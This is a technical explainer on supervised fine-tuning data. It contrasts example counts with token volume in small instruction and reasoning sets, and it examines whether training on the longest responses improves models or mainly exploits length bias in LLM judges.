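# Token volume versus example count in small fine-tuning sets for instructions and reasoning

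## What is counted when a fine-tuning set is called small?

In pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, books and code. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with more questions. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect demonstrations, each with a prompt and a response worth imitating, and train the model further to predict the responses.

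Demonstration sets used to contain tens of thousands of examples, sometimes millions. Then, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a 65-billion-parameter model into a capable assistant with exactly 1,000. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a strong reasoner in mathematics and science on 1,000 worked solutions, and in *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 817. The full titles of *LIMA* and *LIMO* both contain "less is more", where "less" refers to the number of examples.

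Examples have no fixed size, though. One response may be a single sentence and another a ten-page solution to an olympiad problem, but each counts as one example. Whether a thousand examples is a small amount of data therefore depends on which of several units is used.

### From text to weight updates

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token of ordinary web text averages about 0.8 words, or a little over four characters, according to *Will we run out of data?* (2022). The number of tokens in a text varies somewhat with the tokenizer, the program that splits it. On the same 1,000 web pages, three common tokenizers averaged 621, 645 and 653 tokens per page.

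During SFT the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next in the demonstration. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write the loss for a whole example in the usual form:

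loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over response tokens only

The model takes the prompt as input, but prompt tokens don't count toward the training loss. A 5,000-token response therefore provides 5,000 tokens to predict, while a 50-token response provides 50. Those 5,000 predictions are not independent lessons, because much of a long text is easy to predict from what precedes it.

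In reasoning sets, each response is a trace (the written reasoning, also called a chain of thought) followed by the final answer, and the loss is computed on both. The responses usually come from another model, called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student.

The weights do not change after every token. The training software gathers a batch of examples, computes the loss over all of them, and then makes one update to the weights. One full pass over the set is an epoch. This gives a simple formula:

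updates ≈ example count × epochs ÷ batch size

*Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026) uses 50,000 examples for one epoch in batches of 64, which takes 782 updates, the last on a partly filled batch. For s1 the formula gives 1,000 × 5 ÷ 16, or about 313 updates, but the actual number was 315 because each of the five epochs ends in a partial batch. LIMA's schedule of 15 epochs with batches of 32 comes to about 470 updates, but Zhou and colleagues picked their final models by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, after roughly 160 to 310 updates.

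### Count, length, volume and exposures

Five quantities describe how much training a set provides:

- Example count (N) is the number of distinct examples in the set.
- Mean length (L) is the average number of response tokens per example.
- Token volume (V) is the number of distinct response tokens in the set, V = N × L.
- Token exposures are the response tokens the model processes in training with repeats included, V × epochs.
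- Updates are the changes to the weights, about N × epochs ÷ batch size.

*A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues, 2025) defines "dataset volume" as N × L, the number of examples times their average length in tokens. This equals the total token count, but the paper writes it as a product to draw attention to the dataset's composition, since many short examples and a few long ones can have the same total.

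Suppose three sets hold 5 million response tokens each, and a developer trains on each with the s1 schedule of five epochs and 16 examples per batch.

| | Many short | Middling | Few long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example count (N) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Mean length (L) | 500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Token volume (V) | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Token exposures | 25 million | 25 million | 25 million |
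| Updates | 3,125 | about 313 | about 156 |
| Response tokens per update | 8,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Response endings the model sees | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The two sets match only in volume and exposures. The set of short examples covers twenty times as many prompts as the set of long ones and produces twenty times as many updates, each computed from a twentieth as much text. The difference in the last row is easy to overlook. Zhou and colleagues put a special token at the end of every response, and a model learns when to stop from such tokens. Sets of equal volume can therefore give very different amounts of practice at stopping. This may affect the termination rate, which is the share of a model's outputs that end on their own before reaching the token limit.

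A token-matched comparison uses sets with equal token volume but different example counts. It is the obvious way to separate the effect of tokens from that of examples, but it does not remove every other difference. With batches of 160, 16 and 8 examples, all three sets would yield about 313 updates of 80,000 tokens each, but they would still differ in the number of prompts, the length of the responses and the number of endings. Some developers get a similar effect by filling each batch to a fixed number of tokens. The recipe in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, packs 65,536 tokens into each batch. The number of updates then depends on the amount of text, including prompts, and the formula based on example count no longer applies.

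Repeated passes over the data also affect the comparison. Ten epochs on the 1,000 medium-length examples show the model 10,000 examples, as many as one epoch on the short set. But the ten epochs total 50 million tokens and the single epoch totals 5 million, so matching the number of examples shown does not match the amount of text.

### How averaging gives length a hidden weight

Training software has two common ways to reduce the token losses in a batch to the single number it needs to update the weights. Token averaging takes the mean loss over all response tokens in the batch. Example averaging takes the mean loss within each response, then averages those means.

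Token averaging and example averaging give the model different training objectives on the same data. In a batch with one response of 100 tokens and one of 10,000, token averaging gives every token a weight of 1/10,100, so the long response carries 99% of the total weight. Example averaging gives each response half the weight, so a token in the short response counts 100 times as much as one in the long response (1/200 versus 1/20,000). If the model's mean loss is 2.0 on the short response and 0.5 on the long one, the batch loss is about 0.51 with token averaging and 1.25 with example averaging.

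One averaging rule treats responses unequally, and the other treats tokens unequally. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that the choice can bias a model towards overlong reasoning or against approaches that need many tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differ only in the line of code that does the averaging. One drifts towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones. Both works discuss reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own outputs and a bias can compound. In SFT the responses are fixed in advance, so the effect on output length may differ, but the averaging rule still determines how much a long demonstration counts relative to a short one.

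*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes token averaging as the standard for SFT. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) started with token averaging, then switched to averaging per conversation to reduce the dominance of long outputs.

Sometimes a bug determines whether the loss is averaged over tokens or over examples. Large batches rarely fit into memory, so the software splits them into pieces and processes these one after another or on different chips. If it averages within each piece and then averages the results, every piece counts equally however many tokens it contains. When each piece holds one response, as is common with long responses, this is example averaging, whatever the developer intended. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* identifies the error in three popular training frameworks (OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early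 versions of verl), of which only verl had fixed it by April 2026. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, traces unexpectedly poor results to a related problem in the widely used Transformers library. Tulu 3's developers mostly switched to summing the losses without dividing at all. Even if an older experiment on a small set is reported as using a token average, that may not settle how much the long examples weighed.

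Even correct token averaging equalises tokens only within a batch. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, explains that the divisor is the batch's token count, so each token in a batch with little text gets more weight. In the three-set example above, with 16 examples per batch, a token from the short set has a weight of 1/8,000 in its update, and a token from the long set has a weight of 1/160,000.

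These weights describe shares of the loss, which are not the same as shares of the learning. AdamW, the usual algorithm for updating a model, rescales each step according to the recent history of the gradients (measures of how small changes to the model's weights would alter the loss), so *Rethinking Length-Based Training* cautions against reading loss weights as ratios of weight changes. *LESS* (2024), a paper on selecting training data, also observes that longer responses tend to produce smaller gradients when the loss on an example is averaged over its tokens. Under example averaging, a long response with half of the loss may therefore have less than half of the influence on the model's weights.

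### Six sets by example count and by tokens

Alpaca-52k, the standard large set in this literature, consists of 52,002 mostly short examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took its 1,000 longest responses to make Alpaca-1k-longest. Muennighoff and colleagues selected s1K, the 1,000 examples used to train the s1 model, from a pool of 59,029 questions with traces by Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. This report uses the full pool as its large distilled reasoning set, where "distilled" means that a teacher model wrote the responses.

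| Set | Example count (N) | Mean length (L), tokens | Token volume (V) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-52k | 52,002 | 51 to 65 | 2.7 to 3.4 million | Zhao and colleagues (low), Wang and colleagues (high) |
| Alpaca-1k-longest | 1,000 | 257 | 0.26 million | Zhao and colleagues |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 531 to 685 | 0.53 to 0.69 million | Zhao and colleagues (low), weighted mean of the lengths in Zhou and colleagues (high) |
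| s1K | 1,000 | about 4,700 | 4.7 million | Total from Muennighoff and colleagues, mean derived from it |
| LIMO | 817 | at most 16,384 | at most 13.4 million (estimate) | Training limit in Ye and colleagues, an upper bound |
| s1 full pool | 59,029 | about 3,600, traces only | about 212 million (estimate) | Mean trace length from Muennighoff and colleagues |

The figures are precise enough for ratios but little else. The high figure is 1.26 times the low one for Alpaca-52k and 1.29 times for LIMA. Such similar gaps in two unrelated sets suggest different tokenizers or counting rules, although the gaps are larger than the 5% spread between tokenizers on web pages. The s1K total may include the questions. LIMO's row is the least reliable. Its volume would be about 3.8 million tokens if its responses were as long on average as those in s1K, but that length is only a guess.

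LIMA and s1K each have 1,000 examples, one fifty-second as many as Alpaca-52k, but they contain very different amounts of training text. LIMA has about a fifth as many tokens as Alpaca-52k, on either way of counting, while s1K has between 1.4 and 1.8 times as many. s1K has seven to nine times as many tokens as LIMA.

Example count and token volume agree more closely within reasoning data. s1K has 1.7% of the examples in its parent pool and roughly 2.2% of the tokens, so it is small relative to that pool by either measure.

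Text can be spread unevenly within a fine-tuning set. The examples in Alpaca-1k-longest make up 1.9% of Alpaca-52k but contain nearly 10% of its response tokens. If the loss is averaged over tokens, they therefore have about five times the weight of an average example in training on the full set.

Training for more epochs on the smaller set can close the remaining gap in tokens. Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for three epochs on Alpaca-52k and 15 on LIMA. By their own token counts, each run processed about 8 million tokens, counting repeats, even though Alpaca-52k has 52,000 examples and LIMA has 1,000. The totals would be somewhat lower if many texts exceeded the length limits. With a batch size of 128, the Alpaca-52k run made about 1,220 updates and the LIMA run about 117. Five epochs on s1K come to about 23.5 million tokens, almost three times as many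 as either run.

### The hypothesis and the tests

The small sets matter beyond their low cost because they bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed along with their own set. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a small set should be enough. Muennighoff and colleagues and Ye and colleagues offer similar explanations for their reasoning results, but *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) suggests that reasoning may be less superficial than style.

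Testing such claims requires evaluating the trained model. Assistant responses usually have no answer key, so human raters or another language model compare two responses and choose the better one. These judges may have a length bias, meaning they prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Wang and colleagues found that a GPT-4 judge's preferences correlated strongly with the number of unique tokens a model produced. This complicates comparisons between training sets that also differ in length.

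Reasoning models face questions with definite answers, and three benchmarks recur:

- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year, all with whole-number answers. AIME24 is the 2024 edition. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.
- MATH500 is a selection of 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. One problem is worth 0.2 points.
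- GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics at doctoral level. One question is worth about 0.5 points, and experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%.

A difference in scores is less reliable on a test with fewer problems. AIME24 has only 30, so the standard error for a model that solves half of them is about 9 points. It is about 3.5 points for a score of 60% on GPQA Diamond and a little over 1 point for 90% on MATH500. Ye and colleagues average the results of 16 answers to each AIME24 problem, which removes much of the luck in a single attempt but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

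Scores also depend on the evaluation procedure. s1 and LIMO both start from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Before any further training, Muennighoff and colleagues measured that model at 26.7% on AIME24, while Ye and colleagues measured it at 16.5%, a gap of about three problems with no difference in training data.

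## Does training on the longest responses make better assistants or only wordier ones?

Zhao and colleagues chose the examples in Alpaca-1k-longest by response length alone. They selected examples the same way from Evol-Instruct-70k, a set whose instructions ChatGPT had rewritten to make them more complex. When GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the quality of Alpaca's examples from 1 to 5, most of the longest ones got 3.5, below the 4.5 that an earlier selection method, AlpaGasus, required.

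They defended the rule by arguing that long responses contain more to learn from, are harder to memorise and force a model to stay on topic. The training loss fell more slowly on the longest examples than on randomly chosen or short ones. This is consistent with their being harder to learn, but random noise is also hard to learn, so evidence that the extra text is useful has to come from how the trained models perform.

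Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set and collected answers to 1,030 instructions from five test collections. GPT-4 scored each pair of answers from 1 to 10, once in each order, because judges tend to favour one position. Google's PaLM 2 then judged the same pairs. With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on Alpaca-1k-longest won 46.3% of its comparisons with the LIMA model, lost 28.3%, and tied the rest. The 18-point gap is about seven times its standard error, so the choice of test prompts can't explain it. The same model also beat those trained on all of Alpaca-52k and on AlpaGasus-1k, the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo graded highest.

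A more direct test of the rule compares the longest 1,000 examples with 1,000 random ones and the 1,000 shortest from the same source. Here PaLM 2 judged the pairs. The last column gives scores on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale.

| Source | Against random: win / tie / loss (%) | Against shortest: win / tie / loss (%) | MT-Bench: longest, random, shortest |
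|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-52k | 72.1 / 18.0 / 9.9 | 97.0 / 2.6 / 0.4 | 3.96, 3.74, 1.78 |
| Evol-Instruct-70k | 39.7 / 29.1 / 31.2 | 93.4 / 4.9 / 1.7 | 4.27, 4.03, 2.34 |
| Open-Hermes (about 1 million) | 84.3 / 10.4 / 5.3 | 95.9 / 3.5 / 0.6 | 4.18, 4.06, 1.46 |

Very short responses are clearly bad training data, but the case for choosing the longest responses over a random sample is weaker than it looks from the 72.1%. On Evol-Instruct the margin shrinks to 8.5 points, and on MT-Bench the longest examples lead random ones by at most 0.24 points out of ten. A judge comparing two answers only picks the better one, so a small but consistent difference, such as an extra paragraph of detail, can produce a lopsided win rate.

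Open-Hermes doesn't fit well with one possible explanation of the Evol-Instruct result, that length helps only where ordinary responses are too short. Its examples average 354 tokens according to *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024), yet the longest ones beat a random sample there by the widest margin of all. The explanation would fit Alpaca, where a random response is about 50 tokens long.

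AlpacaEval 2.0 scores all the models on the same 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The table gives win rates in percent, with the average answer length in characters in brackets.

| Training set | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-52k | 2.74 (586) | 3.42 (450) | 3.90 (556) |
| AlpaGasus-1k | 2.69 (745) | 4.91 (502) | 4.87 (540) |
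| LIMA | 2.74 (1,360) | 6.76 (1,197) | 5.64 (1,097) |
| Alpaca-1k-longest | 3.16 (1,810) | 7.13 (937) | 4.80 (1,104) |
| Alpaca-1k-longest, rewritten | 6.00 (1,732) | 11.74 (1,170) | 8.44 (1,646) |

Excluding the rewritten set, the longest examples rank first on two base models and third on Llama-2-13B, behind LIMA and AlpaGasus-1k. Within Evol-Instruct, the 1,000 longest examples reach 4.09%, while the 1,000 with the best GPT-3.5-Turbo grades reach 4.32% with answers over a third shorter. Most of these gaps are small. At a win rate of 3% on 805 prompts, the standard error is about 0.6 points if each judgement is either a win or a loss, so 3.16% against 2.74% is close to a tie.

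### What else changes when the responses get longer

When the number of examples is fixed, choosing the longest responses also increases the number of training tokens. The win over a random Alpaca sample could therefore come from longer responses or from about five times as much text.

LIMA is a problem for both explanations. Its 1,000 responses are about twice as long as those in Alpaca-1k-longest, and Zhao and colleagues trained on both sets for the same number of epochs, yet the judges preferred the model trained on Alpaca-1k-longest, which had seen about half as much text. The sets also differ in source, with LIMA's responses coming mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and Alpaca's from a language model. When the base model was Llama-2-13B, however, the judges preferred the model trained on LIMA. Still, the twofold difference in tokens evidently matters less than the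 other differences between the sets.

Rewriting the responses had a much larger effect. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to criticise each of the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses and then write a better one. The instructions and the number of examples stayed the same, but the win rate rose from 3.16% to 6.00% on Llama-2-7B and by more than 60% on the other two base models. The trained Llama-2-7B model's answers became slightly shorter. On Evol-Instruct, rewriting raised the win rate from 4.09% to 5.12% and shortened the model's answers by 31%. The rewriting prompt invited changes to the level of detail, so the training responses may have changed in length. But the gain clearly didn't depend on teaching the model to write more, and the most obvious explanation is a better teacher.

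The win over the full Alpaca set is harder to interpret because the two runs used different training recipes. The full-set run made about ten times as many updates as the 1,000-example runs (roughly 1,220 against 117). The learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay also differed, as did the context window, the most text the model could take in at once, which was 512 tokens for the full set and 2,048 for the small ones. The difference in context window matters most for Evol-Instruct, whose 1,000 longest responses average more than twice the length of LIMA's, so well over 1,000 tokens. If the software cut off whatever didn't fit, as is usual, the model trained on the full set wasn't trained on the ends of most of those responses.

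A comparison at 9,000 examples avoids the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues trained on the 9,000 longest Alpaca responses and on the 9,000 examples that AlpaGasus selected for quality using GPT-3.5-Turbo's grades. They used the full-set training recipe for both, and training on the longest responses still won on all five test collections. This supports choosing examples by length rather than by those grades, but it doesn't show that a small set beats the full dataset.

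Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar result in parallel while keeping the training settings fixed. The scores below are the share of wins minus the share of losses, plus one, so 1.0 means an even match.

| Longest responses from | Against the full set | Against a random sample of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.47 | 1.36 |
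| WizardLM (Evol-Instruct), 4,200 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.28 |

Dolly is a set of 15,000 examples written by people. Shen first tried 1,000 examples from WizardLM as well, but that model lost to the one trained on the full set, which is why the table shows 4,200. The longest thousand therefore isn't a dependable substitute for a better pool. Zhao and colleagues also got better results from the full set when they trained Mistral-7B on Open-Hermes. Training on the longest 1,000 examples gave an MT-Bench score of 6.83, or 6.97 when they sampled each source separately, compared with 7.22 for the full million.

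Selecting by length also changes which tasks the model practises. Shen sorted the instructions behind Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses by their main verb and found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" accounted for 70% of them. A model trained on that subset gets far more practice at composing text, which many of the test prompts ask for, than one trained on a random sample. *ProDS* (2025) used its own selector to pick 5% of Alpaca, then rebuilt that subset with responses as long as possible while preserving the distribution of meanings. Performance hardly changed. The original subset was already carefully selected, so this isn't a comparison with random examples, but it does suggest that some of the apparent benefit of length comes from the kind of task that calls for a long answer.

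### How much of the win comes from the judge

Length bias can be large enough to produce results like these on its own. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. The model's weights were the same each time, and the concise prompt still asked for all the necessary information.

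Zhao and colleagues knew of the problem and tried several controls. On the 1,030 test instructions, the models trained on LIMA and Alpaca-1k-longest wrote answers of similar average length, so length could hardly explain that result. But on AlpacaEval, the Alpaca-1k-longest model's answers were a third longer than the LIMA model's.

One test made the weaker opponents, Alpaca-52k and AlpaGasus-1k, write longer answers by blocking the token that ends a response until they had written 150 tokens. This made their answers about as long as those of Alpaca-1k-longest, which both judges still preferred. But a model that has to continue after finishing its answer will mostly produce padding. The test shows that padding doesn't win over GPT-4, but it is weaker evidence of how GPT-4 judges a model that goes into detail without being forced to.

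Controlling length through prompts gave a fairer comparison. Zhao and colleagues asked the opponents for a set number of paragraphs, or asked the Alpaca-1k-longest model to use as few words as possible. The prompts worked on Mistral-7B, but no version they tried worked on Llama-2-7B. Alpaca-1k-longest beat Alpaca-52k with slightly shorter answers, averaging 184 tokens to 197. It also beat AlpaGasus-1k, averaging 158 tokens to 143. These wins are the paper's best evidence that the model's answers are better as well as longer, although they cover only one base model and don't include LIMA as an opponent.

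They also doubled the output limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens for their best Llama-2-7B model, which was trained on the rewritten set with noise added to its inputs. Its average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, but its win rate barely changed, from 7.88% to 7.83%. The higher limit affects only answers that were still running at 2,048 tokens, and each of those could gain at most another 2,048. At four to five characters per token, the average increase of 677 characters means that roughly 7% of answers or more had failed to stop by the old limit. So GPT-4 gives no credit for runaway text, but this is a much easier test than whether it overrates complete answers that include extra detail.

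Human raters also preferred the model trained on the longest responses. In 425 judgements on 100 prompts, it won 71.0% against the Alpaca-52k model. Participants were told to ignore length and tone. The preference is therefore not unique to GPT-4, but it could still partly reflect length bias, because Dubois and colleagues report that AlpacaEval's developers had found similar biases in human raters. The Alpaca-52k model was also the easiest opponent available. It gives brief answers and was trained with a different recipe.

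Shen examined why GPT-4 prefers the longer answers. On one test collection, the model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses beat the full-set model 151 times, tied 36 times and lost 65 times. Shen read 50 of the wins along with GPT-4's explanations. In 33, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, a choice Shen agreed with. In another four, GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it was more detailed.

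Shen took the 4 errors in 50 as a sign that the judge is reliable, and they are too few to overturn the result. The 33 cases matter more, because they show that about two thirds of the wins were decided by detail alone. If those wins became ties, about 51 wins would remain against 65 losses, although some losses would presumably become ties too. Whether the model is a better assistant or a wordier one then depends largely on whether a user wants the extra detail.

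Tests with fixed answers need no judge, and they rank the training sets differently. Zhao and colleagues used four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1%. Training on Alpaca-1k-longest or AlpaGasus-1k added about a point, while LIMA reached 55.9% and the rewritten long responses reached 56.4%. LIMA lost to Alpaca-1k-longest in the judged comparisons but beat it by almost two points on these benchmarks. All of these models had the same pretraining, so the gap probably reflects how well each one uses what it learned there.

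One of the paper's sample answers shows a risk of extra detail. Asked for a five-day trip around Switzerland, the Alpaca-1k-longest model wrote a full, readable plan but recommended a supposedly famous local cheese that doesn't exist. The LIMA model did worse on the same request, repeating the same restaurants until its answer was cut off.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Length-controlled AlpacaEval replaces these separate checks with a statistical correction. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

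chance of winning = logistic(quality gap + c × tanh(length gap ÷ s) + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. The quality gap is one number for each model. The length gap is the model's answer length minus the baseline's on a given instruction, and s is the standard deviation of those gaps. The coefficient c measures how strongly length affects the verdict for that model. Because tanh levels off, going from long to extremely long adds little. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

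Take two hypothetical models with the same quality gap of −1.5 and the same c of 1, and ignore the instruction term. One always writes answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other always one standard deviation shorter. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the formula gives:

| | Sum inside the logistic | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-winded model | −1.5 + 0.76 = −0.74 | 32% | 18% |
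| Terse model | −1.5 − 0.76 = −2.26 | 9% | 18% |

The raw scores suggest that one model is more than three times as good as the other. The corrected scores are equal.

The correction raised the GPT-4 Turbo preview's score from 22.9% to 41.9% when it was told to be concise, and lowered it from 64.3% to 51.6% when it was told to be detailed. The benchmark's ranking of 38 models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with a p-value of 0.07, the improvement may be due to chance.

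The correction treats the whole effect of length as bias, so a model also loses credit for longer answers that win because they cover more of the question. An advantage that remains after the correction is therefore good evidence of quality, but one that disappears may have been partly deserved. The formula also doesn't adjust for other features that can sway a judge, such as bulleted lists.

The AlpacaEval scores in Zhao and colleagues' paper are raw win rates, and correcting them for length could easily change their order. The original Alpaca-7B, which writes very short answers, rises from 2.6% to 5.9% when Dubois and colleagues control for length. That increase is about eight times the gap between Alpaca-1k-longest and Alpaca-52k on Llama-2-7B.

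Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, later tested the longest-response rule with the correction in place. They trained for three epochs on 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4, a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4. Their other judged test was Arena-Hard, scored with a correction for style. Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) is a rival selector that favours examples where the instruction does little to help a model predict the response. T-SHIRT is their refinement of IFD. Each cell gives Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen2.5-7B second.

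| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Average of six fixed-answer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 9.10 / 8.81 | 5.20 / 11.50 | 53.93 / 66.62 |
| Random 5% | 8.13 / 16.45 | 5.50 / 14.70 | 55.05 / 61.08 |
| Longest 5% | 11.91 / 19.15 | 6.80 / 14.30 | 59.31 / 70.27 |
| IFD 5% | 8.20 / 16.01 | 7.20 / 15.60 | 60.01 / 70.48 |
| T-SHIRT 5% (k = 50) | 9.64 / 18.94 | 6.70 / 16.40 | 60.39 / 70.91 |

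Training on the longest responses produced the highest length-controlled AlpacaEval score of any selection on both base models. This is the strongest evidence that long responses do more than teach a model to please a judge that favors length. The advantage doesn't fully carry over to Arena-Hard, where training on the longest responses scored slightly below training on a random sample with Qwen2.5-7B.

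Most of the longest responses' lead over random selection on the fixed-answer tests comes from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.1% there after training on random examples, 84.6% after training on the longest, and 77.1% after training on the full set. On the other five tests, the lead is only about one point on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen. A model doesn't learn arithmetic from 2,600 general-purpose examples, so a plausible explanation for the GSM8K gap is that short responses teach the model to state a result without writing out the steps, while long ones preserve its habit of writing them out.

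A second study that used length control was less favourable to the longest responses. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) chose 5,000 Evol-Instruct examples in several ways and trained Llama-2-13B on each selection. Training on the longest responses scored 5.86% raw and 7.04% with length control. A method that avoids near-duplicates scored 4.91% raw but 9.55% with length control, which reversed their order. The paper's own selector scored 22.81%, above the 19.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is surprising for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 examples, especially since the same selector led the longest responses by less than five points on a test of following explicit instructions.

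IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. Llama-2-13B met all the requirements in 19.4% of prompts after training on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses, and in 36.2% after training on all of Alpaca. Training on the full set involved about ten times as many updates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. With the 3,000 longest responses, the model reached only 21.8%, compared with 30.3% when it was trained on the 3,000 examples with the longest instructions. Long responses seem to teach a model mainly to give detailed answers, rather than to follow instructions exactly.

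### Why length works, and what beats it

Yang and colleagues also tried to measure how much there is to learn in a long text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. Across Alpaca, the length of a text and the number of features it activated had a correlation of 0.92, which they took as support for the idea that long responses contain more learnable information.

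The correlation is less informative than it looks, because almost any count of different things in a text goes up as the text gets longer, whether or not a model can learn from them. *MADS* (2026), which selects examples by the neurons they activate, treats this as a possible flaw in its own method and checks that the method isn't just picking long instructions. A stronger test would compare sets with equal numbers of tokens, to see whether 1,000 long responses activate more features than 5,000 short ones. Yang and colleagues' selector also depends on length, since it goes through the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest.

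Several later selectors do beat the longest-response rule with shorter responses. In *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024) compare selection methods at equal example counts and equal numbers of updates. Their method, IterIT, picks a new 5% of the data before each epoch, looking for examples that the current model finds difficult and whose wording doesn't repeat what it has already picked. On Llama-3-8B, these were the averages over seven fixed-answer tests:

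| Selection | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 47.41 | 53.61 | 56.61 |
| Longest 5% | 57.84 | 59.97 | 59.75 |
| Deita 5% | 53.49 | 57.42 | 59.03 |
| GraphFilter 5% | 56.51 | 61.45 | 59.64 |
| IterIT 5% | 58.74 | 62.20 | 60.29 |

On Alpaca, selecting the longest responses beats every other selection method except IterIT. It beats Deita, which relies on scoring models trained with ChatGPT's labels. Its advantage shrinks on the two datasets with better responses. On Alpaca-GPT4, GraphFilter, which selects for both difficulty and varied instructions, overtakes it.

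The responses IterIT selects are shorter than those in the subset of longest responses but longer than those in every other selection. The overlap Jia and colleagues report implies that the two subsets share about two thirds of their examples. IterIT is therefore best seen as a correction to the length rule that replaces about a third of the longest responses with shorter but more useful ones.

The choice of selector also matters less on a stronger base model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full set, the longest responses and IterIT scored within 0.4 points of one another on Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. Fu and colleagues used the same model and the same Alpaca-GPT4 data with a different mix of tests, and found a gap of 3.7 points between the longest responses and the full set. Two studies with nearly the same design can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the effect exists.

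Some rival selectors also choose examples partly by length. For subsets of 10,000 examples, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports average response lengths of 317 tokens for IFD, 115 for another selector called SelectIT, and 193 for its own method. Comparing the longest examples with the most difficult ones, as chosen by IFD, may therefore partly be a comparison of two response lengths.

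Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *H-MSAE* that Deita's quality scorer, by contrast, favours short examples. This may help explain Deita's weak results on Alpaca, where the examples it selected were shorter than the average response.

Work from 2024 onwards mostly keeps the length rule but also tries to keep the examples varied. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* reports that most selection methods did better on WildChat, a noisy collection of real conversations averaging 1,142 tokens, than on the cleaner but shorter OpenHermes. It then groups the examples into clusters and selects by length within each one, which generally gave the best results of any method tested. Clustering stops essays and stories from filling the selection, but it does not show whether the benefit comes from length or from the additional tokens.

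By 2026, selecting the longest examples had become a standard control. *OnceSelect* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, includes a baseline to test whether a selector's gains come simply from picking samples with more tokens. *DeGMatch* (2026) runs the longest-example rule on reasoning data. Cui and colleagues call the rule a strong baseline for instruction data, though they don't include it in their main comparison.

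Packing ties the number of training updates to the lengths of the chosen examples, so a comparison with equal example counts may give the longest responses more updates as well as more text.

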